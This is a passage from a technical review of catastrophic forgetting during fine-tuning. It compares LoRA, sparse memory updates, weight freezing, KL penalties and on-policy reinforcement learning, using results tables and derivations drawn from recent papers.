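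LoRA did less well in the FINCH experiments. When Qwen3-4B was trained on the new facts, LoRA scored 82.3%, almost matching standard fine-tuning, and lost 7.4 points of general ability, compared with 9.6 for standard fine-tuning. On Galician, LoRA lost 13.4 points and standard fine-tuning lost 14.3.

A learning rate that looks safe after one task may still cause forgetting after several. In *GAIN* (2026), LoRA at a rate of 0.0003 caused almost no forgetting after training on one domain of text, but after eight domains in sequence, forgetting had raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by an average of 10.2%. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on three tasks in sequence without catastrophic forgetting, but three tasks are an easier test than eight.

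*GAIN* proposes changing the model by multiplication instead of adding a matrix to its weights. With this method, Mistral-7B's perplexity on the first domain was 23.1% below the original model's just after training on it and 22.1% below after training on seven more domains. With LoRA at a learning rate of 0.001, it went from 30.9% below to 44.4% above. LoRA had learned more, though, with perplexity just after training on each domain averaging 9.9% below the original model's, compared with 7.1% below for multiplication.

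LoRA can also use importance weights. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalises changes to the LoRA weights according to the curvature of the loss on sample data standing in for the old training set. Even with a simple diagonal approximation of the curvature, the method kept about 4 points more of the old performance than plain LoRA. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further but slowed learning or left it incomplete. Samples that covered a wider range of old material gave better protection.

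### Training a few memory slots

If two inputs depend on entirely different weights, learning one cannot disturb the other. Sparse memory fine-tuning is meant to approximate this separation with memory layers, which hold a large table of slots and look up only a few of them for each token. Fine-tuning updates a small number of slots and freezes everything else.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses TF-IDF, a ranking method from text search, to choose which memory slots to update. It favours slots that the model uses often on the new examples and rarely on other text. This works like a crude importance weight, since a slot used often on other text is unlikely to change.

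On factual questions, the method gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than either full fine-tuning or LoRA, so it did not forget less merely because it learned less. But the experiments covered only facts, for which looking up documents is an obvious alternative, and the method requires a model with memory layers.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models. It also tests a second way of choosing slots, based on KL divergence, which improved retention when the new examples gave only a weak training signal. On the factual question sets TriviaQA and SimpleQA, the sparse method adapted quickly with minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and severely damaged performance on school mathematics problems. Full fine-tuning can usually learn facts well, as the FINCH results show. Its poor learning here may therefore reflect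 badly chosen settings, which leaves the size of the sparse method's advantage uncertain.

### Freezing most of the network

In a linear model, the shortest weight change that corrects an error is longer when fewer weights can be trained, as it was when only one gain was adjusted on Adaline. If the input is spread evenly over the weights and only a tenth of them can change, the correction is about 3.2 times as long as when all of them can. If the old inputs are also spread evenly in all directions, the average squared disturbance to their outputs is ten times as large.

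He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, worked out when freezing some weights is still better. They analysed a linear model with random inputs that learns two tasks. For each task, the model makes the smallest change that fits the new data, either to all the weights or only to a task-specific group. Their condition for freezing to cause less forgetting is easier to meet when the best values of the trainable weights barely differ between tasks, the data contain little noise, and those weights account for much of the first task. Having too few trainable weights is also risky, because the terms for noise and for changes in the frozen part grow very large as the number of trainable weights falls towards the number of training examples.

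They then trained image classifiers on tasks in sequence. CUB-200 is a set of bird photographs in 200 classes.

| Test | All weights: accuracy just after learning | All weights: forgetting | Most frozen: accuracy just after learning | Most frozen: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 23.3 points | 90.4% | 21.1 points |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 60.7% | 24.8 points | 57.4% | 24.0 points |
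| Shuffled MNIST | 97.8% | 30.8 points | 97.5% | 29.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks | 79.4% | 46.7 points | 78.3% | 45.9 points |
| CUB-200 in 20 tasks | 71.6% | 40.5 points | 69.2% | 36.5 points |

Freezing reduced forgetting in every row, but it also reduced learning. On CIFAR-100, it reduced learning more than it reduced forgetting. Final average accuracy with and without freezing never differed by more than 1.1 points.

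Freezing worked better when tasks were more alike, as the theory predicts. It reduced forgetting by 1.6 points instead of 0.9 when He and colleagues made the CIFAR-100 tasks share classes, but increased forgetting by 0.8 points when they corrupted some of the bird photographs to make the tasks less alike.

One method adjusts the number of trainable blocks for each task according to how well that task's gradient agrees with the previous task's. On Split CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy just after learning each task to 67.3%, compared with 60.7% when all the weights could change, but forgetting fell only from 24.8 points to 24.2.

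## Measuring change by the model's outputs

Lower learning rates, low-rank updates and frozen weights limit how far training moves the weights, but users notice only changes in a model's answers. The sizes of these two changes can differ widely. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights in turn. The weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) are about 99 apart, yet they give the same output for every input. Starting from (100, 0.01), raising the second weight by just 0.01 doubles every output.

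Weight distance is a poor predictor of forgetting in language models too. Joshi and colleagues could not use it to identify the runs that forgot catastrophically, and *Geometry Conflict* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.48 in absolute value between update size and forgetting.

The minimal disturbance principle is about responses the model has already learned, so a distance between outputs fits it better than a distance between parameters. But comparing outputs requires a choice of inputs, and the inputs from earlier training are often unavailable.

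### KL divergence

A language model's output is a set of probabilities for possible answers. The KL divergence between two such distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} .$$

KL divergence is zero when the output distributions of the original and trained models are identical, and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order of the two models, which is original first in forward KL and trained first in reverse KL.

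Suppose the original model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and training changes these to 0.99 and 0.01. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{forward: }&0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.01}=1.61,\\
\text{reverse: }&0.99\ln\tfrac{0.99}{0.5}+0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.5}=0.64 .
\end{aligned}$$

If the second answer's probability fell to zero, forward KL would be infinite but reverse KL would be only 0.69. Forward KL is therefore very sensitive to the loss of answers the model used to give.

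For a small weight change $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs is close to $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$ in both directions, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix for the inputs used in the comparison. Elastic weight consolidation, which uses the diagonal of $F$ for the old data, therefore roughly penalises changes in the model's outputs on that data.

### Penalties on output change

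Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem proposed learning without forgetting for image classifiers in 2016. Before training on a new task, their method records the old network's outputs on the new task's images. Training then fits the new labels while penalising departures from the recorded outputs. The method needs no images from earlier tasks, but it measures changes in the old behaviour only on the new task's images.

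Developers use a similar penalty in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers among those it produces. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, write the objective for a question $x$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the model in training, and the reward $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is reverse KL, and the questions come from the new task.

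The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the original model is right 20% of the time, the ideal model is right 65% of the time with $\beta=0.5$ and practically always with $\beta=0.05$. Even the weaker penalty, $\beta=0.05$, keeps the probabilities of the right answers in their original proportions to each other.

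Chen and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion weights with the penalty at $\beta=0.05$ and without it. Learning and forgetting were about the same, except when Llama models trained on instruction-following. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues trained models that handle images and text on five tasks in turn. The penalty lowered accuracy just after learning at all three model sizes. It raised the 4-billion-weight model's final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%, but did not raise final accuracy consistently across sizes. The reinforcement learning methods DAPO and GSPO drop the penalty to make learning easier.

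### The forgetting law

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed an empirical law that forward KL, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets of its old tasks. If this holds, developers can monitor forgetting without any old data.

They tested it most thoroughly on ParityMNIST, a task in which a network sees a handwritten digit and may name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers for a 4. They first trained a small network on 500 of these images, each labelled with a randomly chosen correct answer, together with 500 images of clothes from the FashionMNIST dataset. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothes.

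One form of this further training labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used random labels, either 0 or 4 for even digits and either 1 or 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer of the right parity. Using 15 learning rates and saving checkpoints during training gave about 500 models to compare for each method.

When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against forward KL on the digits, the results from all the methods fell on one curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% in language models trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The researchers attributed the weaker fit to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

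Other measures predicted forgetting on the clothes less well.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Straight-line (L2) distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
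| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |

Neither the distance the weights moved nor the number of weights that changed predicted forgetting. Some runs moved the weights a long way without causing forgetting, while others caused it with small moves. Reinforcement learning seemed to leave many weights unchanged only because low-precision arithmetic had rounded small changes to zero.

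The low Fisher-weighted figure is surprising because Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the weighting from old-task inputs, so for small steps the weighted measure should approximate the change in the model's outputs on the old task. Many of the runs probably changed the parameters too much for that approximation to hold.

The table omits the most obvious alternative to new-task KL, which is KL measured on the old task's clothing images. Shenfeld and colleagues consider this impractical for large models, which have too many old abilities to list, but they could have measured it in ParityMNIST, which has only one old task. Without that measurement, one can't tell whether new-task KL captures anything more than the change in old outputs.

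### The labelling that changes the model least

If KL on the new task determines forgetting, then training on the correct answers closest to the model's existing ones should cause the least forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues constructed such labels for ParityMNIST by taking the pretrained network's probabilities for each image and finding the closest distribution that gave probability only to correct answers.

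Suppose the network is given an even digit and assigns each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. The closest fully accurate distribution gives every even label 0.2, at a reverse KL of 0.11. The reverse KL rises to 1.02 if the network splits the probability equally between 0 and 4, and to 1.71 if it always chooses 0, because it must then remove all probability from 2, 4, 6 and 8 as well as from the odd labels.

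The paper's formula minimises forward KL, which is infinite here for any labelling that gives the odd digits zero probability. This is a technicality, because if the labelling instead gives them a tiny fixed probability, the same proportions among the even digits minimise both forward and reverse KL.

Supervised training on these labels gave the best balance of learning and forgetting in the experiment, ahead of reinforcement learning, which tends towards solutions close to the original network. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's balance. The answers the network learned evidently mattered more than the training algorithm.

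This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters chose the labels. But the labels also changed the size of the gradients. The average gradient at the network's output is the difference between its predicted probabilities and the target ones. In the example, this difference is about 14 times as large when the label is always 0 as with the closest labels. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a smaller KL from that of smaller gradients.

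### Weaker results in other models

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks. For a Llama model with a billion weights, reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles produced a KL of 70.6 and no forgetting. Supervised training of the same model on instruction-following produced a smaller KL, 61.1, but its performance on other tasks fell by 26.2 points. Even within a single task, a smaller KL sometimes came with more forgetting. On general knowledge questions, training on the model's own initial answers led to a KL of 39.3 and a drop of 34.6 points, while training on a larger model's answers led to a KL of 48.4 and a drop of 28.9 points.

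*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar split on the arithmetic puzzles. Evolution strategies train a model by trying random changes to its weights and favouring those that score well. Accuracy on an old task fell as KL rose with this method, but stayed stable over a wide range of KL with reinforcement learning.

### Context distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which a collection of news articles does not provide. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) proposes a method for such material, distillation via split contexts (DiSC). DiSC makes two copies of a model and freezes one as the teacher. The teacher receives the beginning of a document and outputs probabilities for each word of the next sentence. The other copy, the student,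 is trained to match these probabilities without receiving the beginning.

The loss is the KL divergence from the teacher, which sees the earlier text, to the student, which does not. Training changes little where the earlier text doesn't affect the prediction, because their predictions already match. Elsewhere, the student has to store the missing information in its weights. The model therefore learns from a better-informed version of itself instead of copying the document word for word.

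They tested four models on 5,000 invented news articles that contradicted known facts, and on 3,226 biomedical documents. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-7B after training on the news articles.

| Training | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% | 78.7% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 40.9% | 65.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 40.1% | 69.8% | 27.6% | 75.0% |
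| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 35.6% | 75.9% | 43.5% | 78.7% |
| Fine-tuning, rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 81.7% |
| DiSC, rate chosen to limit forgetting | 44.2% | 77.7% | 44.3% | 76.2% |

A suitable learning rate alone prevented most of the forgetting in standard fine-tuning. DiSC's main advantage was that it learned 4 to 11 points more on the news across the four models, for a similar loss of old abilities. The KL penalty was unreliable. On the news, it preserved nearly all of a smaller Qwen model's mathematical ability but made a Llama model slightly worse at following instructions.

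Fine-tuning most harmed the abilities that the models had gained after pretraining, such as following instructions. Across the seven tests of old ability, the gain from that later training correlated with the loss from fine-tuning at 0.56 to 0.98, depending on the model. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained state. The calculation exaggerates the link somewhat, because both quantities include the model's score before fine-tuning, so any error in that score affects both.

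They also tested the forgetting law, by correlating KL on the training documents with the loss of old abilities.

| Model and documents | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

The negative correlations are the opposite of what the law predicts. But each rests on only six points, and none exceeds 0.81 in size, the usual threshold for statistical significance with so few points. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting, which left less for KL to predict. These results don't confirm the law in a realistic setting, but they are too weak to refute it.

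### Why new outputs might predict old damage

Output change on old inputs does limit forgetting, and the proof is short. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 rates each answer to an old question. Changing the answer distribution can't shift the average score by more than the total variation between the old and new distributions, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of answers. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Averaging over old questions gives

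$$|\text{change in average score}|\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{old}}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{before}}(\cdot|x_{\text{old}})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{after}}(\cdot|x_{\text{old}})\big)} .$$

Luo and colleagues prove a version of this bound, as do Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026) in *CRAFT*. A KL of 0.02 over whole answers limits the loss to 10 points. KL adds up over tokens, so staying within 0.02 on 200-token answers allows an average of only 0.0001 per token.

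The forgetting law uses KL on new questions instead, and has no such guarantee. For small updates, Hossen and colleagues connect the two through a ratio that compares how sensitive the old and new outputs are to the update. This ratio is not known in advance and can be large for unrelated tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no explanation of the mechanism. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the law and builds further theory on it.

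The interference formula for the LMS rule suggests an explanation. The new output and an old one both change in proportion to the same error, so one change predicts the other if the overlap between the two inputs stays the same. Every ParityMNIST run used the same network design and the same pair of tasks, so the overlap may have varied little. Chen and colleagues pooled different tasks and models, so there is no reason to expect a single curve. The bound that Prashant and colleagues used for FINCH also fits this explanation, because the learning rate and the loss on new examples also affect how fast the new outputs change.

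On this account, the law should fail when the overlap changes. In the earlier two-weight example, the LMS change and the longer change (0, −0.75) both move the new output by 0.6, but only the first damages the old answer. New-task KL is the same for both. Projection methods work by finding updates like the second, so the law isn't useful for judging them.

Overlap can also be unusually harmful when a new task contradicts an old one. In *CFA* (2026), reinforcement learning on several ordinary text tasks changed average scores on old tests by less than a point. But training a model on arithmetic with redefined operators lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 25.5% to 13.8%.

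Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, measured output change on both kinds of task. They trained models on mathematics and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that compares each distribution with the average of the two. In some runs, a second model guided training by giving its own probabilities for each token of the first model's answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with divergences in hundredths.

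| Training | Output change on mathematics | Output change on other tasks | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.70 | 2.63 | −4.5 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.06 | 0.34 | +0.2 points |
| Guided by Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 1.00 | −2.7 points |
| Guided by a copy of itself that sees the solution | 2.31 | 0.19 | −0.5 points |

Guidance from Qwen3-8B changed the model's mathematical outputs far less than reinforcement learning did but caused much more forgetting. Xu and colleagues suggest that guidance from a different model transfers that model's general tendencies along with its mathematics, and that these tendencies affect answers on every subject. Across the five models they studied, forgetting was more consistently related to output change on the other tasks than to output change on mathematics.

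Luo and colleagues designed a method to limit change in the old outputs without storing old data. They assumed that the weights that moved most during earlier tasks matter most for those tasks, so the method penalises further movement of those weights. On their five tasks, the 4-billion-weight model's accuracy averaged 69.7% just after learning each task and 67.3% at the end. With GSPO, the best of the other reinforcement learning methods, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 55.9%. KL on the earlier tasks also stayed much lower with Luo and colleagues' method. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights hardly helped, with a final accuracy of 56.2%.

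## Training on the model's own answers

Like a penalty, the choice of training answers may limit changes in a model's outputs. On-policy training uses answers the current model has just produced, and reinforcement learning is its main form. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually relies on answers from people or other models, some of which the model itself would almost never have given. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training by its nature finds a solution close to the original model, without any penalty.

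### One round of sampling and filtering

Suppose a question has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, to which the original model gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. Only A and B are correct. In one round of training, the model samples answers, a checker marks them, and an update makes the correct ones more likely. Of 100 samples, about 30 will be A and 10 will be B. If the trainer discards the rest, a model that matched the remaining samples would give A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.25, keeping their original ratio of three to one.

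Other distributions are also fully correct, but they are further from the original model.

| Fully correct distribution | Reverse KL |
|---|---|
| A 0.75, B 0.25 (the filtered samples) | 0.92 |
| A 0.5, B 0.5 | 1.06 |
| Always A | 1.20 |
| Always B | 2.30 |

The filtered samples always give the nearest fully correct distribution in reverse KL. Let $p$ be the original distribution, $p(S)$ the total probability it gives to correct answers, and $p_S(y)=p(y)/p(S)$ the filtered distribution. For any $q$ that gives probability only to correct answers,

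$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{y\in S}q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(S)\,p_S(y)}=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_S)-\ln p(S).$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the other term is zero only when $q=p_S$. Supervised training has no such tendency. If the person writing the answers always prefers B, the model has to move to the last row of the table.

### The RL's Razor theorem

Shenfeld and colleagues use this lemma to derive a theorem about policy gradient methods, which change the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward. According to the theorem, these methods converge to the fully correct model with the smallest reverse KL from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues call this principle RL's Razor.

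The proof treats training as alternately filtering the current model's answers and fitting the model to those that remain. It assumes finitely many answers, rewards of 0 or 1, and at least one model within reach that is always correct. The models within reach must also form an exponential family, in which log probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. Each fit must be exact, or the errors must add up to a finite total. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form such a family.

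The exact fit is a problem even in the four-answer example, because a real policy gradient step moves only part of the way towards the filtered answers before the model samples again. Suppose training adjusts one score per answer, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The expected step changes each score by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. A's score therefore rises three times as fast as B's at first, and the gap between them keeps growing. With very small steps, the trained model at 99% accuracy gives A about 97% and B less than 2%, whereas the nearest model with that accuracy would give them 74% and 25%. The trained model's reverse KL is 1.07 instead of 0.86. It is still much closer to the original than a model that always answers B, so in this case training does tend to stay close to the original, as the theorem predicts,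 but it doesn't reach the nearest model.

The proportions do stay the same if the correct answers start out equally likely. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves this for a linear classifier trained with exact policy gradients. Supervised training of the same model also fits the style of the examples, such as a preference for A over B. This can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers, and so damage earlier learning even when every example is correct.

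The theorem also concerns reverse KL on the training questions, but forward KL best predicted forgetting in the forgetting-law experiments. Neither the theorem nor its proof covers the model's outputs on other questions.

### On-policy answers or negative examples?

In their main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried many settings for both reinforcement learning and supervised training, so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, left scores on older tests nearly unchanged, while supervised training lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

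Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and uses the wrong ones as negative examples. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions. One was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

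| Method | Source of correct answers | Uses wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model being trained | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model being trained | No |
| SFT | Another model | No |
| SimPO | Another model | Yes |

1–0 Reinforce gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0. It retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO retained them about as poorly as SFT. The two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, also reached the same new-task accuracy as the other two with a much smaller KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that the better retention comes from using on-policy answers rather than negative examples.

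Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. With SFT, accuracy on the first set fell from 95.2% to 76.1%, and the final average was 54.0%, compared with 62.9% for mixed supervised training. Reinforcement learning roughly matched mixed training. On a separate test of general knowledge, the original model scored 52.1%, the SFT model 40.1% and the model trained by reinforcement learning 54.2%.

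They credit the way reinforcement learning concentrates its updates on questions within the model's ability, having found that neither the KL penalty nor written-out reasoning was the main cause. If all eight answers in a GRPO group are wrong, each reward equals the average, so the rewards produce no update. In contrast, SFT's gradients are largest where the supplied answer is least likely.

Shenfeld and colleagues describe this as an appeal to negative examples and say that their four-method comparison contradicts it. But 1–0 Reinforce also leaves the model unchanged when every sampled answer is wrong, while SFT and SimPO train on every question. The comparison therefore fits both explanations. Lai and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between them either, because their learning rate for SFT was ten times the rate for reinforcement learning.

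Chen and colleagues sampled answers from the original model, kept the correct ones and used them for ordinary supervised training. This leaves out every question the model never solved and uses the filtered distribution that, by the lemma, is nearest to the original. Yet for a similar gain on the new task, this training caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially.

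One possible reason is that a few samples do not represent the whole distribution. In the four-answer example, suppose the data contain only one correct sample per question. A model that fits this data perfectly will always answer A on three quarters of such questions and always B on the rest, for an average reverse KL of 1.48 instead of 0.92. Fresh samples let the other correct answers reappear. A learning rate ten times lower also reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same new-task accuracy even after ten passes.

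### Forward and reverse KL as training objectives

Other theoretical work compares the model in training with a target distribution instead of with the original model. Supervised training minimises the forward KL, from the target to the model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, from the model to the ideal solution of the reinforcement learning objective. Forward KL heavily penalises a model for missing any of the target's answers, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on a few, so one might expect reverse KL to cause more forgetting.

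Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation that used bell curves to represent the old and new behaviour. They measured learning and forgetting by how much the model's curve overlapped each of these, from 0 to 1. When the model was a single bell curve, forward KL caused less forgetting, as expected. For a gain of 0.9 on the new behaviour, forward KL lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old behaviour and reverse KL lost 0.70. When the model had two bell curves, forward KL lost 0.12, while reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new behaviour and left the curve for the old behaviour almost unchanged.

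Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. In their simplest case, the old and new behaviours share no outputs, the model already represents both perfectly, and training only sets the share $b$ of probability that goes to the old one. Forward KL on new data alone is then

$$\ln\frac{1}{1-b},$$

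which keeps falling until $b=0$. The model discards the old behaviour although it could have represented both. Reverse KL towards a target that gives the old behaviour a share $a$ is

$$b\ln\frac{b}{a}+(1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a},$$

which is smallest at $b=a$. For overlapping bell curves, they also prove that reverse KL barely disturbs an old component that is already correct, with an effect that shrinks exponentially as the two behaviours move apart.

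This comparison changes the target as well as the direction of the KL. Forward KL towards the mixed target would also be smallest at $b=a$, and reverse KL towards the new behaviour alone would be infinite for any $b$ above zero. The old behaviour therefore survives in this model because the target includes it. A KL penalty can include the old behaviour in the target by tying the model to its original outputs, but the theory does not explain why reinforcement learning often forgets little without such a penalty. The theory also assumes that old and new behaviour compete for probability on the same question, whereas a language model's old and new tasks usually involve different questions.

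### Changes inside the model

If reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, it should also change the model's internal activity less. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how similarly the original and trained models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a score with a maximum of 1. When the two methods had reached similar accuracy on a new task, the score was 0.94 for reinforcement learning and 0.56 for SFT.

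In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked at attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Before and after training a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on science questions, they searched for the set of heads, or circuit, that it used to answer chemistry questions.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of the original circuit kept |
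|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | – |
| After SFT | about 265 | 52% |
| After reinforcement learning | about 296 | 68% |

The original circuit contained about half of the model's heads, so even randomly chosen circuits of these sizes would contain 46% and 51% of its heads. The supervised model's circuit therefore overlapped with the original only slightly more than expected by chance, while the reinforcement learning model's overlap was clearly greater. But the search used chemistry questions, so it shows how training changed the way the model does the new task and gives only indirect evidence about old abilities. The two models were also not independent, because the reinforcement learning started from the supervised model.

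The model trained by reinforcement learning forgot less on old tasks, even though its outputs on those tasks had a larger KL from the original model's. This is consistent with the bound in the previous section, which only limits how much a given KL can lower a score. A model can change its wording a lot and still give correct answers.

### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

In "RL Forgets!" (July 2026), Luo and colleagues challenged the idea that reinforcement learning by itself protects old abilities. They argued that earlier tests were too easy. The datasets that Lai and colleagues used were two to seven years older than the model, which may already have seen similar material. Luo and colleagues instead chose five tasks from 2025, including ones involving medical images, navigation and financial charts. The original model did poorly on these tasks and generally gave their correct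 answers lower probability than it gave the correct answers in the older datasets.

The table shows results for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The forgetting score covers the first four tasks, and the last column is the average score on eleven tests of older abilities. The original model averaged 59.5% on those tests. Dr.GRPO and GSPO are variants of GRPO.

| Training | Accuracy just after learning | Final accuracy | Forgetting score | Older abilities |
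|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 28.1 points | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 13.6 points | 53.1% |
| Dr.GRPO | 55.3% | 44.7% | 13.2 points | 51.8% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 17.7 points | 50.9% |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT, but it still caused a lot. On navigation, the model trained with GRPO finished at 15.3%, below the 20.8% it had scored before any training. GSPO produced larger gains than SFT and caused less forgetting, so smaller gains can't explain its advantage.

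Training on a single new task can also do serious damage. *CFA* trained separate models on three of these tasks. Accuracy on a test of counting objects in pictures fell by as much as 67% of its original value, but average scores on older tests stayed flat because gains on science and reasoning tests offset the loss. SFT was worse, with a loss of 78.8% on its most affected test.

*CFA* also used the ParityMNIST task, on which Shenfeld and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning preserved old knowledge well. In *CFA*, however, GRPO lowered accuracy on pictures of clothes from 88.7% to 16.7%. Shenfeld and colleagues had first trained their network on both digits and clothes, with an extra input marking which kind of image it was seeing. The network in *CFA* had learned only clothes, so its first answers about digits reflected no useful knowledge of the task. The advantage of training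 on a model's own answers probably depends on the model already being able to produce some sensible ones.

### When the model is its own teacher

Reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole answer, while self-distillation gives feedback on every token, from a copy of the model that has seen extra information such as the solution. *Denser ≠ Better* (July 2026) compared one such method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), with GRPO.

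SDPO learned faster at first. After training on mathematics, it scored 56.4% on competition problems, up from 32.7%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. But accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 81.6% to 74.5% with SDPO, compared with 80.8% for GRPO. After further training on science, tool use and programming, SDPO's mathematics score had dropped to 34.4% and its tool-use score was 9.9%. A version of SDPO whose teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step fell to near zero after the third task and stayed there. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

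The paper's theorem explains why on-policy answers were not enough. SDPO samples from the model, but the teacher sets the target. Suppose the teacher in the four-answer example is given a solution that uses B, and assigns 0.2 to A, 0.7 to B and 0.1 to the wrong answers, split in their original proportions. This target has a reverse KL of 1.10 from the original distribution, while the nearest distribution with the same accuracy has 0.55, so the excess is 0.55. The theorem shows that this excess is never negative, and is zero only if the teacher matches the nearest distribution throughout. Linking the excess to forgetting, however, depends on the forgetting law.

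Part of SDPO's damage came from how far it moved the weights. After the mathematics training, *Denser ≠ Better* kept only the 16 strongest directions of change in each weight matrix and halved their size. The score on competition problems fell to 50.2%, still above GRPO's, while the score on logic puzzles recovered to 79.4%.

### Separating the answers from the learning rate

Comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning usually change several things at once. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar varied them separately in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (September 2026). They trained small Llama and Qwen models (the students) to match the probabilities of larger teacher models on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. They compared the two models' probabilities on answers written by either the student or the teacher. They combined each source of answers with forward KL (from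 teacher to student) and reverse KL, at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00005.

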